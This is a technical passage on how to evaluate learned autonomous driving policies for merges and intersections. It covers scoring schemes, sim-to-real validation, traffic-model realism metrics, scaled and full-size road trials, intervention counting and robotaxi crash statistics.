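| Average delay | Compared later | 14 s | 6 s |
| Merges within the jerk limit | Compared later | 90% | 88% |

Brisk fails on collisions, so its shorter delay does not count. Patient is the only policy left.

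A weighted sum gives the opposite verdict. Take a score that is half safety (the percentage of merges without a collision), 30% speed (100 for no delay, falling to 0 at 60 s) and 20% comfort (the percentage within the jerk limit):

Patient = 0.5 × 99.97 + 0.3 × 76.7 + 0.2 × 90 = 91.0

Brisk = 0.5 × 99.82 + 0.3 × 90 + 0.2 × 88 = 94.5

Brisk scores higher overall than Patient, although it crashed six times as often. Safety has the largest weight, but the two safety figures differ by only 0.15 points, while the speed figures differ by 13 points. To put Patient ahead, the tester would have to give safety 80 times the weight of speed.

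Giving every crash a score of zero, as nuPlan does, would still leave Brisk ahead of Patient. If speed counted for 60% of the score and comfort for 40% in each merge without a collision, the averages would be about 82 for Patient and 89 for Brisk. Brisk's 18 zeros in 10,000 merges lower its average by less than 0.2 points.

Suppose the developers retrain Brisk, and the new version has four collisions in 10,000 fresh merges, an average delay of 8 s and 91% of merges within the jerk limit. Its collision rate could be as high as 0.09%, which is within the collision limit, so it passes if it also meets the other two limits. The choice then depends on delay and comfort, and the new version is better on both. It had one more collision than Patient, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

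### Ordered rules and trade-off curves

Pass-or-fail limits are a simple form of ordered rules. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) describes a fuller version, in which each rule has a measure of how badly a car violates it and some rules rank above others. In one of its examples, avoiding at-fault collisions ranks above avoiding collisions that others cause. A gain on a lower rule cannot offset a loss on a higher one, so driving faster cannot make up for extra crashes.

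Strict ordering has its own weakness. It would choose Patient over the retrained Brisk because three collisions are fewer than four, and the 6 s difference in delay would never count. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, deals with this by giving each rule a threshold:

violation = max(risk − threshold, 0)

The risk can be an average, a worst case or a CVaR, and all options below the threshold are treated as equally good on that rule. Wongpiromsarn uses the formula to compare planned paths, but a tester can also apply it to whole policies by measuring the risk over all episodes. With a collision threshold of 0.10%, Patient and the retrained Brisk both have a violation of zero, so they are compared on the next rule.

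Rulebooks can also leave two rules unranked. If nobody is willing to rank the passenger's delay against the braking forced on other drivers, and each of two policies is better on one of them, the rulebook does not determine which policy is better overall. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) avoids this by giving every rule a priority level, which always produces an order but requires someone to set the levels in advance.

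A trade-off curve lets the tester compare policies before choosing how to weight delay against forced braking. The tester plots the delay and forced braking measured at each level of assertiveness, with one curve for each policy. If one policy has less delay at every level of braking, it is better under any weighting. If the curves cross, the better policy depends on how much braking is acceptable. For example, Patient might have the shorter delay when followers brake at no more than 2 m/s², and Brisk when the limit is 2.8 m/s². Each point on the curve needs its own collision test, because a policy that passes at one setting may fail at a more assertive one.

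## Checking whether simulation predicts real driving

Almost every result so far comes from a simulator, which can miss failures that happen in reality or produce failures that would not. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) calls the first error false confidence and the second a false alarm. It reviews 235 studies of the difference between simulation and reality, known as the sim-to-real gap. Only 61 of them reported measures from more than one of four families: sensing, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Measuring only how lifelike the camera images are doesn't show whether the simulator's collision rate is right.

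### Four sources of the gap

For a merge or intersection, a tester can separately check what the policy observes, how the vehicle responds, how other drivers behave, and which situations occur, all without road-testing the policy.

In an object-level simulator, the tester can add errors and delays to the positions that the policy receives, and increase them until the collision rate rises. If the rate stays flat up to a position error of 0.5 m and the real sensors err by 0.3 m, position errors alone are probably not a problem. Some of the simulated errors need to last, because a vehicle can travel much further during a long detection failure. A car approaching at 14 m/s gets 1.4 m closer if the sensors miss it for a tenth of a second, but 14 m closer if they miss it for a full second. The simulator can also reproduce blocked views by drawing a line from the sensor to each vehicle and hiding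 the vehicle if a van or lorry blocks that line.

A tester can compare a camera-based policy's decisions on real images with its decisions on simulated versions of the same images. In *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), the endpoints of the planned four-second paths differed by a median of 0.15 m, and the decision to go or stop matched in 99.0% of frames. This is close agreement, but the 1% of frames where the go-or-stop decisions differed could include the moment when a car pulls out.

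Image quality alone is a poor guide to how well simulation predicts real driving. In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) took a network trained on real images and tested it on computer-generated versions of real scenes. Its score for identifying roads, walkways and vehicles fell from 46.0 to 37.6, but its planning score fell only from 62.3 to 61.0.

Simulating vehicle response requires a different kind of noise. *Shift & Drift* (2026) adds errors to the execution of a planned path, some of them correlated over time. The correlation matters because independent errors partly cancel out. A constant speed error of 0.5 m/s puts the car 2.5 m out of position after five seconds, while errors of the same typical size that change independently every tenth of a second typically put it only about 0.35 m out.

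The tester should also add a delay to the simulated controls. At 14 m/s, brakes that respond 0.3 s late add 4.2 m to the stopping distance. To check whether the simulated response is realistic, the tester can feed steering and pedal commands recorded from the real vehicle into the simulated one and compare how the two move. A policy may cope with sensor noise or a braking delay but not with both, so the tester should also combine them in the same run.

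To check the other drivers in the simulation, the tester needs recordings of human merges in similar traffic. The tester can then compare how often simulated and recorded drivers accept gaps of each length when merging, and how much headway they leave behind them. *nuPlan-R* similarly compares the distributions of time to collision in simulated and recorded traffic. Comparing averages is not enough, because the average headways could match even if a tenth of recorded merges leave a headway below 0.5 s and no simulated merge does.

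The tester can also replay the merging car's recorded path, let the traffic model drive the car behind it, and compare how soon that car starts to brake in the simulation and in the recording.

The last check is to count how often each situation occurs at the real site. Suppose a policy collides in 0.1% of merges in light traffic and 1% in congestion. A test with equal numbers of each would give a collision rate of 0.55%. If a tenth of merges at the real site are congested, the expected rate there is 0.19%. The tester should also list any situations that appear in the recordings but never in the test.

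### How the Waymo challenge scores traffic

*The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) introduced a widely used test of how realistic simulated traffic is. Waymo is not holding a formal competition in 2026, but the leaderboards remain active, according to its *Challenges* page.

A traffic model receives a map and about one second of recorded movement, and generates 32 versions of the next eight seconds. For each road user and each feature, such as speed, the scoring program builds a histogram of the simulated values. It then looks up how common each recorded value is in that histogram:

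feature score = exp(average of ln p(xₜ))

Here xₜ is the recorded value at time t, and p(xₜ) is the share of simulated values in the same histogram bin. If 20% of the simulated speeds fall in the recorded speed's bin at one moment and 5% do at another, the score over those two moments is √(0.20 × 0.05), or 0.10. A model that never reproduces what the real driver did scores close to zero.

The overall score is a weighted average of the feature scores. According to Waymo's *Sim Agents* page, the features now cover:

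- speed, acceleration, turning speed and turning acceleration
- collisions, distance to the nearest object and time to collision
- leaving the road, distance to the road edge and, since 2025, running red lights

An exact copy of the recorded driving scored 0.722 rather than 1 on this test under the 2023 rules, because the histogram mixes values from the whole eight seconds.

Cornelisse points out in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy* that collisions and leaving the road now make up half of the score. In one experiment, adding a single collision to each of the 32 versions lowered the score of perfectly copied driving from 0.82 to 0.57. Adding a collision at every time step of just one version hardly changed the score, because the score depends only on whether each version contains a collision.

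Labelling errors also distort the result. In a sample of 5,000 scenes, 4.2% of the recorded paths appeared to contain a collision and 16.3% appeared to leave the road. Cornelisse regards nearly all the collisions as errors in the data. A copy of the human driving with these events removed scored 0.72, which would have placed it 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard.

For merges, the score's most serious weakness may be that it ignores timing. A simulated driver who slows down two seconds too late to let a car in can have the same mix of speeds as one who slows down in time. Cornelisse recommends measuring gap acceptance, yielding and negotiation instead.

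### Realistic traffic may still react badly

A high realism score does not show that simulated drivers will react correctly to a new policy. Competitors in the Waymo challenge simulate both the automated car and the traffic around it. The rules require separate models for the two, but each team builds both, so the challenge never tests a traffic model with a driving policy from outside the team. Montali and colleagues acknowledge that such tests would be valuable.

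*Beyond Simulation* (Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues, 2025) describes a scene in which the traffic model TrafficBots V1.5 drove every vehicle, and the ego vehicle went through an intersection without slowing. In the recording, the ego vehicle had stopped for a yellow light. When the researchers made the ego vehicle repeat that stop, the simulated car behind failed to react and hit it. A policy trained in this traffic could learn that stopping at yellow lights is dangerous.

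They repeated the comparison in 4,393 scenes. In about a quarter of them, taking the ego vehicle out of the model's control lowered at least one of two versions of the realism score by more than 0.05, which was the gap between this model and the leaderboard's best at the time. These drops occurred without a new driving policy, since the ego vehicle was repeating its recorded driving.

*ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests how simulated vehicles react to unfamiliar behaviour, using 2,636 scenes in which the ego vehicle departs from its recorded path, for example by merging at a different place or stopping. When SMART, a model that imitates recorded drivers, controlled every vehicle, the other vehicles caused 0.0125 collisions with the ego vehicle per scene. When the ego vehicle followed its new path instead, they caused 0.1419. Part of this increase is expected, because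 the researchers chose paths that create conflicts. But CATK, a refined version of SMART, reacted no better, with 0.1426 collisions per scene, even though it matched the recordings more closely.

Settings that improve a traffic model's realism score may make its reactions worse. Zhang and colleagues found that traffic models generally reacted better when they updated their plans more than once a second, whereas earlier research had found that slower updates improved realism scores.

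Few collisions would not prove that simulated drivers react realistically. Drivers who always gave way would rarely collide, but they would make an aggressive policy look safe. Recordings also can't show how people would have responded to actions the ego vehicle never took. *ReactDrive* (2026) therefore used human judges, who preferred its simulated reactions in 96.0% of comparisons. This is evidence that the reactions look plausible, but real drivers might still behave differently.

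### What it means to predict

A simulator can predict real driving in three ways. It can give the right value, such as a collision rate of 0.5% when the real rate is 0.5%. It can rank policies correctly even if all its values are too low. Or it can produce the same kinds of failure in the same situations as real driving.

Suppose a tester recreates 200 real encounters in simulation. The policy fails in 10 of the real encounters and 15 of the simulated ones, but only six encounters are failures in both. The simulation therefore missed four of the ten real failures, and nine of its 15 failures were false alarms, even though the overall failure rates of 5% and 7.5% look fairly close. A developer who used it to find faults would spend much of the time on problems that didn't occur in the real encounters.

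Researchers often summarise agreement with a correlation. Pearson correlation, r, measures how closely the points lie to a straight line:

r = sum of (x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[sum of (x − x̄)² × sum of (y − ȳ)²]

Here x is a policy's result in simulation, y is its result on the road, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all policies. Rank correlation, ρ, uses only the order:

ρ = 1 − 6 × sum of d² / [n(n² − 1)]

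where d is the difference between a policy's two ranks and n is the number of policies. Both run from −1 to 1. Here are invented near-miss rates for five policies:

| Policy | Near misses in simulation | Near misses on the road | Rank in simulation | Rank on the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 3% | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2% | 2% | 2 | 1 |
| C | 5% | 7% | 3 | 3 |
| D | 8% | 10% | 4 | 4 |
| E | 12% | 15% | 5 | 5 |

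The Pearson correlation between simulated and road results is 0.99 and the rank correlation is 0.90, but policy A, which ranks best in simulation, has 50% more near misses on the road than policy B. The correlation is high mostly because good policies are easy to distinguish from bad ones, whereas a developer usually has to choose between good ones. Both correlations would also stay the same if every road result doubled, so neither shows that the simulated values match the road values.

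Reliably confirming the ranking of A and B on the road would take about 3,800 merges per policy if their rates were 2% and 3%.

How well simulation agrees with real driving also depends on the measure. *Planner-Controller Interaction for Ackermann Navigation* (2026) compared navigation software in simulation and on hardware with car-like steering. The two rankings agreed well for path-following accuracy, but rank correlation was only 0.60 for time taken and 0.03 for final position error. For path efficiency it was −0.71, so the rankings were closer to reversed. These values are consistent with a comparison of only six configurations, so each is imprecise. Still, validating a simulator for path-following does not show that its delay results are right.

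### Using simulation to reduce road testing

A simulator with the wrong values can still make road tests more efficient. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, pair each real event with a simulation of the same event, then run many more events in simulation only. Their estimate of the average road result is

estimate = average of (F − βG) over the pairs + β × average of G over the extra simulations

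where F is the road result, G is the simulated result, and β is roughly how much F changes when G changes by one. Statisticians call G a control variate.

Suppose the average closest distance to another vehicle in 100 paired events is 10 m on the road and 9 m in simulation, and the average in 1,000 extra simulated events is 8.5 m. Vehicles in the paired events evidently had more room than usual, so with β = 0.9 the method lowers the road estimate by 0.9 × (9 − 8.5) = 0.45 m, to 9.55 m. If the simulator always makes the distance 1 m too short, the error cancels out and doesn't affect the estimate.

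With the best β, n pairs and k extra simulations, the variance of the estimate is

variance = variance of F × [(1 − r²)/n + r²/(n + k)]

where r is the correlation between F and G across events. Extra simulations shrink only the second term. However many there are, the variance can't fall below (1 − r²) times what the same road tests would give alone. A squared correlation of 0.5 can therefore at best halve the variance, or halve the number of road tests needed for the same precision:

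| Correlation (r) | Squared correlation | Fewest real tests that can replace 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 750 |
| 0.71 | 0.50 | 500 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 190 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 20 |

In the example of 200 encounters, the correlation between real and simulated failures is 0.46. At that correlation, even unlimited simulation would reduce the number of road tests needed by only about a fifth.

The savings that Luo and colleagues report come from three separate comparisons, and only one involves cars on real roads:

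| What they compared | Result |
|---|---|
| Two simulation modes in nuPlan, one with fixed traffic and one with reacting traffic | Up to 58% fewer runs of the slower mode in one example |
| A car on real roads and a simulator that reconstructs the same scenes | 69.5–82.9% less variance |
| A four-legged robot and its simulator | 0.3% less variance, or about 6% with a learned correction |

The road comparison used 138 pairs at intersections and 75 on curves, all with the same driving policy. At intersections, the correlation between real and simulated values of the closest distance to another vehicle was 0.995. Adding 781 simulated events reduced the standard error from about 1.0 m to 0.4 m. Reaching the same precision without simulation would have taken 807 real events. For the robot, the correlation was only 0.07, so simulation barely helped until the researchers trained a network to predict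 the real result from the simulated one.

The high correlation on the road is less surprising because each simulation replayed two seconds of the real event and then ran for only eight more. The real and simulated versions therefore started with the same vehicles in the same places, and a car that began close to another would probably stay fairly close in both.

The two road measures were closest distance and distance from the lane centre, and the study reports no such result for collisions. The method estimates only averages, and Luo and colleagues leave conditional value at risk to future work. They also warn that their analysis assumes the tested events are a fair sample of the driving that matters. They calculated the correlation across events with one policy, so it does not show whether the simulator would rank two policies correctly.

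### Agreement with another simulator

Many studies that claim to validate a test that takes little computation compare it with a simulation that takes more. Cao and colleagues propose one such test, called pseudo-simulation. The policy first plans four seconds of driving from a real scene, and the program scores the plan. The policy then plans again from several nearby positions where the car might have ended up, using pregenerated images. Plans from positions closer to the end of the first plan count more. The final score is the first plan's score multiplied by the weighted average of the later plans' scores.

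This method tests whether a policy can recover from small errors without simulating every step. It takes about 13 planning decisions per scene instead of 80. Across 83 planners, its scores had a correlation of 0.89 with nuPlan's closed-loop scores, compared with 0.83 for a test without the second stage.

The correlation may well be lower elsewhere. The researchers chose the weighting partly by checking which version agreed best with nuPlan. Most of the 83 planners were variants of a few designs, and some just continued at a constant speed or acceleration, which makes good and bad planners easier to tell apart. Pseudo-simulation also uses IDM traffic, as nuPlan does, so both can be wrong in the same way about how other drivers react. Cao and colleagues say they do not claim a correlation with real-world driving.

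Offline metrics, such as those used in open-loop tests, need even fewer resources. They compare a policy's decisions with those in a fixed recording. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar tested 82 versions of a driving network in CARLA for *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025). Two established measures of steering error had correlations of only 0.22 and 0.56 with the driving score.

Their own measure gives more weight to errors made when the network's output is uncertain. They estimate this uncertainty by running the network several times with random parts switched off and measuring how much its outputs vary. With this measure, the correlation with driving scores rose to 0.69, which still leaves about half of the variation in those scores unexplained.

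Agreement with another simulator doesn't show that a score predicts real driving, or even that it will agree with a third simulator. Aich and colleagues also tested the score from NAVSIM, the non-reactive benchmark that pseudo-simulation builds on, and found that it predicted results in CARLA less well than it had in nuPlan. They suggest that its assumptions about other road users are too accommodating.

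The metric's tests outside simulation used a small robot and a remote-controlled car. The robot faced traffic lights and moving toys, and the car drove along a walkway with pedestrians. On the longer walkway routes, a plain average of steering and throttle errors tracked the driving score better than the uncertainty-weighted version did. These trials included real cameras, uneven ground and imperfect controls, but they did not include drivers in a queue deciding whether to let a full-size car in.

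## What tests on real vehicles and public roads show

Researchers have tested driving policies trained by reinforcement learning on model cars at a 1:25-scale roundabout, on full-size vehicles at low speed, and on cars following traffic on a busy motorway. None of the physical tests described here used a learned policy to drive a full-size car as it merged with or crossed human-driven traffic. Commercial robotaxis merge with and cross such traffic every day. Their crash records are useful evidence about how to measure safety, but the results can't be credited to reinforcement learning because the software combines many methods.

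### A roundabout for model cars

In *Simulation to Scaled City*, Jang, Remer and colleagues (2018) trained a policy in SUMO to control the first car in each of two queues approaching a single-lane roundabout, while the IDM controlled the cars behind. In simulation, the policy learned to slow the first car in the western queue so that the northern queue could enter first, much as a traffic light on a motorway ramp holds cars back.

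The researchers trained one version of the policy with exact data and another with random errors added to its observations and accelerations. They then ran both on the University of Delaware's 1:25-scale model city without further training. Four cars approached from the west and three from the north.

| Controller | Average time in the test area | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| IDM only | 15.7 s | 24.0 s |
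| Learned, trained without noise | 15.7 s | 20.6 s |
| Learned, trained with noise | 14.8 s | 18.7 s |

The policy trained with noise reduced the longest time by 22% and showed no dangerous behaviour. The policy trained without noise had collisions and pile-ups, but a tester who measured only travel time would have missed them because its average time was almost the same as the IDM's. With only three trials of each learned policy and one of the IDM, the 0.9 s difference in average time could easily be due to chance. The cars also lined up the same way in every trial.

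Chalaki, Beaver and colleagues (2019), in *Zero-Shot Autonomous Vehicle Policy Transfer*, returned to the same roundabout and ran more trials, with random queue lengths and random delays of up to four seconds. They also tried adversarial training, in which a second network alters the first network's observations or actions and is rewarded when the first does badly.

| Training | Trials | Average time | Crashes |
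|---|---|---|---|
| None (IDM only) | 47 | 23.6 s | 0 |
| No noise | 32 | 22.8 s | 0 |
| Random noise in observations | 18 | 23.0 s | 0 |
| Random noise in actions | 37 | 23.1 s | 0 |
| Random noise in both | 26 | 25.8 s | 0 |
| Adversary altering observations | 26 | 21.4 s | 10 |
| Adversary altering actions | 23 | 22.1 s | 0 |
| Adversary altering both | 29 | 22.1 s | 0 |

Only the fastest policy crashed. It accelerated especially hard, and the two cars it controlled hit each other. The policy whose adversary altered both observations and actions cut travel time by 6% without crashing in 29 trials, but so few trials can't rule out a true crash rate of nearly 10%.

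Random noise seemed to prevent collisions in the first study, but in the second, the policy trained without noise never crashed and was faster than all three policies trained with random noise. The studies used different rewards, learning methods and amounts of noise, any of which could explain the conflicting results. Chalaki and colleagues also tested only one trained policy for each method, and another training run might have given a different ranking.

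These tests exposed the policies to real friction and control delays. But overhead cameras measured every car's position to within a millimetre, and the other cars followed a formula, so the tests could not reveal problems with on-board sensors or human drivers.

### Full-size vehicles at low speed

Full-size trials of learned policies at merges and roundabouts are hard to find. *From Simulation to Real World Maneuver Execution using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a policy for entering roundabouts. The researchers validated and tested it on synthetic versions of real roundabouts that it had not been trained on, but the cars already on the roundabout had been trained on every layout.

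*A Decentralized Time- and Energy-Optimal Control Framework for Connected Automated Vehicles* (2019) reports a full-size test through an on-ramp and a roundabout at Mcity, a test track in Michigan. The automated Audi A3 travelled 20% further on the same energy than with a human driver, and took 17% less time. Its controller was designed using optimal control theory rather than reinforcement learning.

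In *Sim2Real-AD*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) moved policies trained in the CARLA simulator to a full-size electric Ford van. In CARLA, the policies received an exact overhead map and controlled the pedals and steering directly. On the van, software built an approximate map from one front camera, and the policies output a speed and curvature for a conventional controller to carry out.

The researchers first made these changes in simulation. These are the training results for a policy called ChatScene-SAC:

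| Setup | Collision rate | Average distance | Collisions per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact map, direct control | 0.85 | 320 m | 11.3 |
| Exact map, new controls | 0.65 | 151 m | 16.3 |
| Camera map, new controls | 0.33 | 72 m | 25.7 |

The collision rate fell by more than half, but the policy also drove less than a quarter as far, and its collisions per kilometre more than doubled. Dividing the average collision rate by the average distance gives lower values, but these also rise, from 2.7 to 4.6 per kilometre. Huang and colleagues attribute the apparent safety gain largely to shorter, more cautious episodes.

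They did not put ChatScene-SAC on the van. They tested DriveVLM-RL and an older policy, VLM-RL, both of which had trained with rewards based partly on models that interpret images and text. Each policy made 20 attempts at each of three tasks on two streets in Madison, Wisconsin, all on one day in December 2025:

| Task | DriveVLM-RL completed | VLM-RL completed |
|---|---|---|
| Following a car | 18 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
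| Passing an obstacle | 16 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Responding to a stop sign, sometimes with a pedestrian nearby | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

At the stop sign, the safety driver intervened in four of DriveVLM-RL's 20 attempts and 16 of VLM-RL's. The difference is large, but DriveVLM-RL's result is consistent with a true intervention rate anywhere from about 6% to 44%. Huang and colleagues credit DriveVLM-RL's reward for the improvement, but they trained only one transferred version of each policy, so luck in training could account for part of it.

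The van's speed limit of 15 km/h also made the tasks easier. A vehicle braking at 4 m/s² stops from that speed in about 2 m, compared with 24 m from 50 km/h. When the researchers replayed recorded camera images to DriveVLM-RL without letting it drive, it requested an average of 30 km/h for images where the software had flagged a hazard at the stop sign, only 2.4 km/h less than for other images. The replay is a rough guide to how the policy drives, but it suggests the speed limit mattered. A separate safety layer could also brake for nearby obstacles, so the completed attempts are results for the whole system, not the policy alone.

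In simulated traffic with cars, motorcycles, bicycles and pedestrians, the transferred DriveVLM-RL policy completed only eight of 30 episodes. Nine ended in a collision and 13 in a red-light violation. The better results on the road therefore reflect easier tasks and are not evidence that the simulator underestimated performance.

In *MILER*, Steinecker, Trescher and colleagues (2026) tested their policy on two vehicles at up to 33.6 km/h, on a 3 km track with hairpin bends, barriers and stretches of tall grass. Each vehicle attempted three laps, and together they covered 17.3 km without human intervention. On its last lap, in rain and fading light, the second vehicle wrongly treated a gap as too narrow and stopped.

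There were no interventions in 17.3 km, but the true rate could still be as high as one every 6 km. The obstacles did not move, and Steinecker and colleagues leave other moving road users to future work.

Much of their success depended on a conventional controller that made the real vehicle follow a virtual car driven by the policy. When the researchers removed this arrangement and applied the policy's commands directly, the vehicle failed to get round the first bend.

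### One hundred cars on a motorway

In November 2022, the CIRCLES consortium, a group of universities, tested cruise controllers on Interstate 24 near Nashville. The test used 100 specially equipped Nissan Rogues, according to Vanderbilt University's *Circles Consortium concluded 5-day open-track study using I-24 Motion Testbed*. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) reports that more than 150 trained drivers took part over five morning rush hours, following two fixed routes through a stretch of road with almost 300 cameras.

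This congestion-control test was meant to save fuel for everyone on the road by smoothing stop-and-go waves, in which dense traffic repeatedly slows and speeds up again. The cruise controllers did not decide when to merge.

*Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues, 2024) describes a learned controller developed for this road. The controller chooses only the car's acceleration, based on the car's speed, the speed and distance of the car ahead, and delayed information about traffic further ahead. The reward penalises fuel use by the car and the vehicles behind it, hard acceleration or braking, and gaps that are too short or too long.

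A fixed rule overrides the network when the car ahead is too close. It calculates a time to collision using an exaggerated speed for the controlled car, and applies the brakes at 3 m/s² if the result is 6 s or less. When both cars travel at 18 m/s, this happens at any gap below about 20 m. If another driver merged 15 m ahead at the same speed, the controlled car would brake at once, even though the gap was not closing. A tester would need to measure how that braking affects the drivers behind.

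In simulation, fuel economy improved by more than 15% in traffic with many stop-and-go waves when one vehicle in 25 used the controller. The wider gaps also reduced traffic flow, but less when other drivers could change lanes to fill them.

Before the large test, Lichtlé, Vinitsky and colleagues (2024, *From Sim to Real*) trained an earlier controller on 772 km of recorded driving. They then checked its software in a robotics simulator, tested it on the vehicle's hardware in simple situations, and ran it on four supervised Toyota RAV4s in motorway traffic. Seven human-driven cars collected measurements.

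*Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) discusses benefits to traffic flow in both simulation and the 100-car test. The simulated fuel savings are not road results. The fleet also used controllers designed with mathematical models during the week of the test, so any effect of the whole fleet can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone.

Such an effect is difficult to measure because nobody can rerun the same rush hour without the test cars. Suppose a fleet tries to smooth traffic on three randomly chosen mornings out of five and drives normally on the other two. There are only ten ways to choose the three mornings, so even if the fleet had no effect, there would be a 10% chance that those three were the smoothest. A firm result would require many more mornings.

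### The stages of a road trial

A trial usually moves from tests where nobody can be hurt to tests in ordinary traffic. Each stage answers different questions about a merge:

| Stage | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Policy runs alongside a human driver but has no control | Whether it copes with live sensor data and makes sensible choices | What would happen after its own actions |
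| Real car among simulated traffic | Real braking, steering and delays in dangerous situations | Whether sensors detect real cars, or how people react |
| Closed track with real vehicles | Sensing and control in staged conflicts | How often those conflicts occur, or how unprepared drivers behave |
| Public road with a safety driver | Natural traffic and the burden on other drivers | What would have happened without an intervention |
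| Public road without a driver | Outcomes when nobody in the car can take over | Rates of rare severe crashes, until the fleet has driven very far |

*Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a learned policy that sets electronic speed-limit signs on Interstate 24. The researchers first streamed live traffic data to the policy and checked its choices, then gave it control of 67 signs in March 2024.

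*Energy-Efficient Driving in Connected Corridors via Minimum Principle Control* (2022) is an example of the second stage, though its controller did not use reinforcement learning. A real car drove among simulated vehicles, and automation improved its fuel economy by 13–15%. This kind of test suits fuel and braking measurements, but the results for a merge still depend on the traffic model, which determines whether simulated vehicles make room.

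On a closed track, a tester can ask a professional driver to hold a steady speed while the policy tries to merge, then repeat the attempt with the driver yielding late. The driver knows it is a test and is ready to brake, so the policy may perform better than it would with an ordinary commuter.

### What interventions measure

An intervention occurs when the safety driver takes control. It does not necessarily mean that a crash would otherwise have happened, because the driver has to act while the policy still has time to brake.

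If a car approaches a stopped queue at 10 m/s and either the policy or the driver can brake at 4 m/s², it needs 12.5 m to stop. A policy that responds in 0.1 s can start reacting 13.5 m from the queue, but a driver who takes a second to react must start 22.5 m away. At that distance, the driver cannot know whether the policy is about to brake. A careful driver will therefore intervene in some cases that would have ended safely, and a more trusting driver will record fewer interventions with the same policy.

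Counting interventions can also miss bad driving. If the policy cuts in and the driver behind brakes hard, the safety driver may have no reason to take over. A policy that waits forever on a ramp may need no interventions either. Huang and colleagues therefore defined stagnation as a separate outcome. At the stop sign, DriveVLM-RL completed 15 attempts and needed intervention in four, which leaves one stagnation. The stopped vehicle in *MILER* is another example, since the reported distance without intervention does not show that one lap was unfinished.

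Evaluations need to count automatic overrides separately. Zhang and colleagues report that up to 98% of final decisions came from their policy without an override by its safety rules. With speed limits set on 67 signs every 30 seconds, the other 2% would still amount to nearly 4,000 overrides a day. Most of those rules keep the signs consistent with one another and with the traffic, so the percentage does not measure crash risk.

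For a merge trial, the tester should record completed merges, stalls, driver interventions, automatic overrides and contacts, and divide each by the number of attempts. The driver should follow written rules for taking over and, where possible, not know which policy is in control. Simulation can then estimate what would have happened without each intervention. If 50 of 2,000 merges need an intervention and eight of those 50 end in a simulated collision, the estimated collision rate is 0.4%. Because that estimate depends on how realistic the simulated drivers are, the tester should publish the 2.5% intervention rate beside it.

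### What robotaxi crashes add

In 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 16 crashes involving vehicles from Avride, which develops automated cars. One of its concerns was "inappropriate assertiveness". An inquiry does not establish fault, and a crash rate cannot be calculated without the distance driven. A collision count alone cannot identify such assertiveness, so a tester would look at the gaps the car accepts, the braking it forces on other drivers, and how often it takes their right of way.

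Waymo's record points to the opposite problem, excess caution. A review of 78 serious crashes involving its vehicles found that when the Waymo vehicle made an error, it was mostly being too cautious. Because the review covers only crashes, it cannot show how often cautious driving prevented one. But it does support measuring unnecessary stops and hesitation as possible safety problems as well as causes of delay.

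In a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Waymo researchers compared human drivers with the company's driverless cars, which had driven 56.7 million miles by January 2025. The cars' rate of injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections was 96% below the human benchmark (95% confidence interval, 87% to 99%). The comparison counts crashes regardless of fault, so it includes any in which a Waymo car merged badly or stopped abruptly but was not held responsible. However, Waymo was evaluating its own product, and the results do not cover later software.

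The human benchmark is open to criticism because human crash data come mainly from police reports, which miss some crashes, whereas an automated fleet records nearly every contact. The two figures for human drivers that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite, one from police reports and one from a San Francisco study, differ by a factor of 33.

Waymo's researchers adjust the human crash rate for unreported injury crashes. If police miss a third of these crashes, the adjustment raises the human rate by half, and omitting it would lower a 96% reduction to 94%. The human benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers. If sober, attentive drivers had a third of the average crash rate, the reduction compared with them would be 88%. Neither change to the human rate would alone eliminate the reduction.

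Other differences are harder to correct for. A robotaxi travelling without passengers has fewer people in it who could be injured. Fleets may also take different routes. Suppose one fleet turns across oncoming traffic 100,000 times in a million miles and crashes ten times, while another makes half as many such turns over the same distance and crashes five times. The second has half as many crashes per mile but the same risk per turn. Intersection crashes per mile therefore depend on both how well a car handles each junction and how many difficult junctions it enters.

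The sample is also far too small for a firm conclusion about deaths, since human drivers at the 2013 national rate would have had fewer than one fatal event over the same distance. The comparison covers surface streets but not motorways, so its intersection result is not evidence about merging from a motorway ramp.
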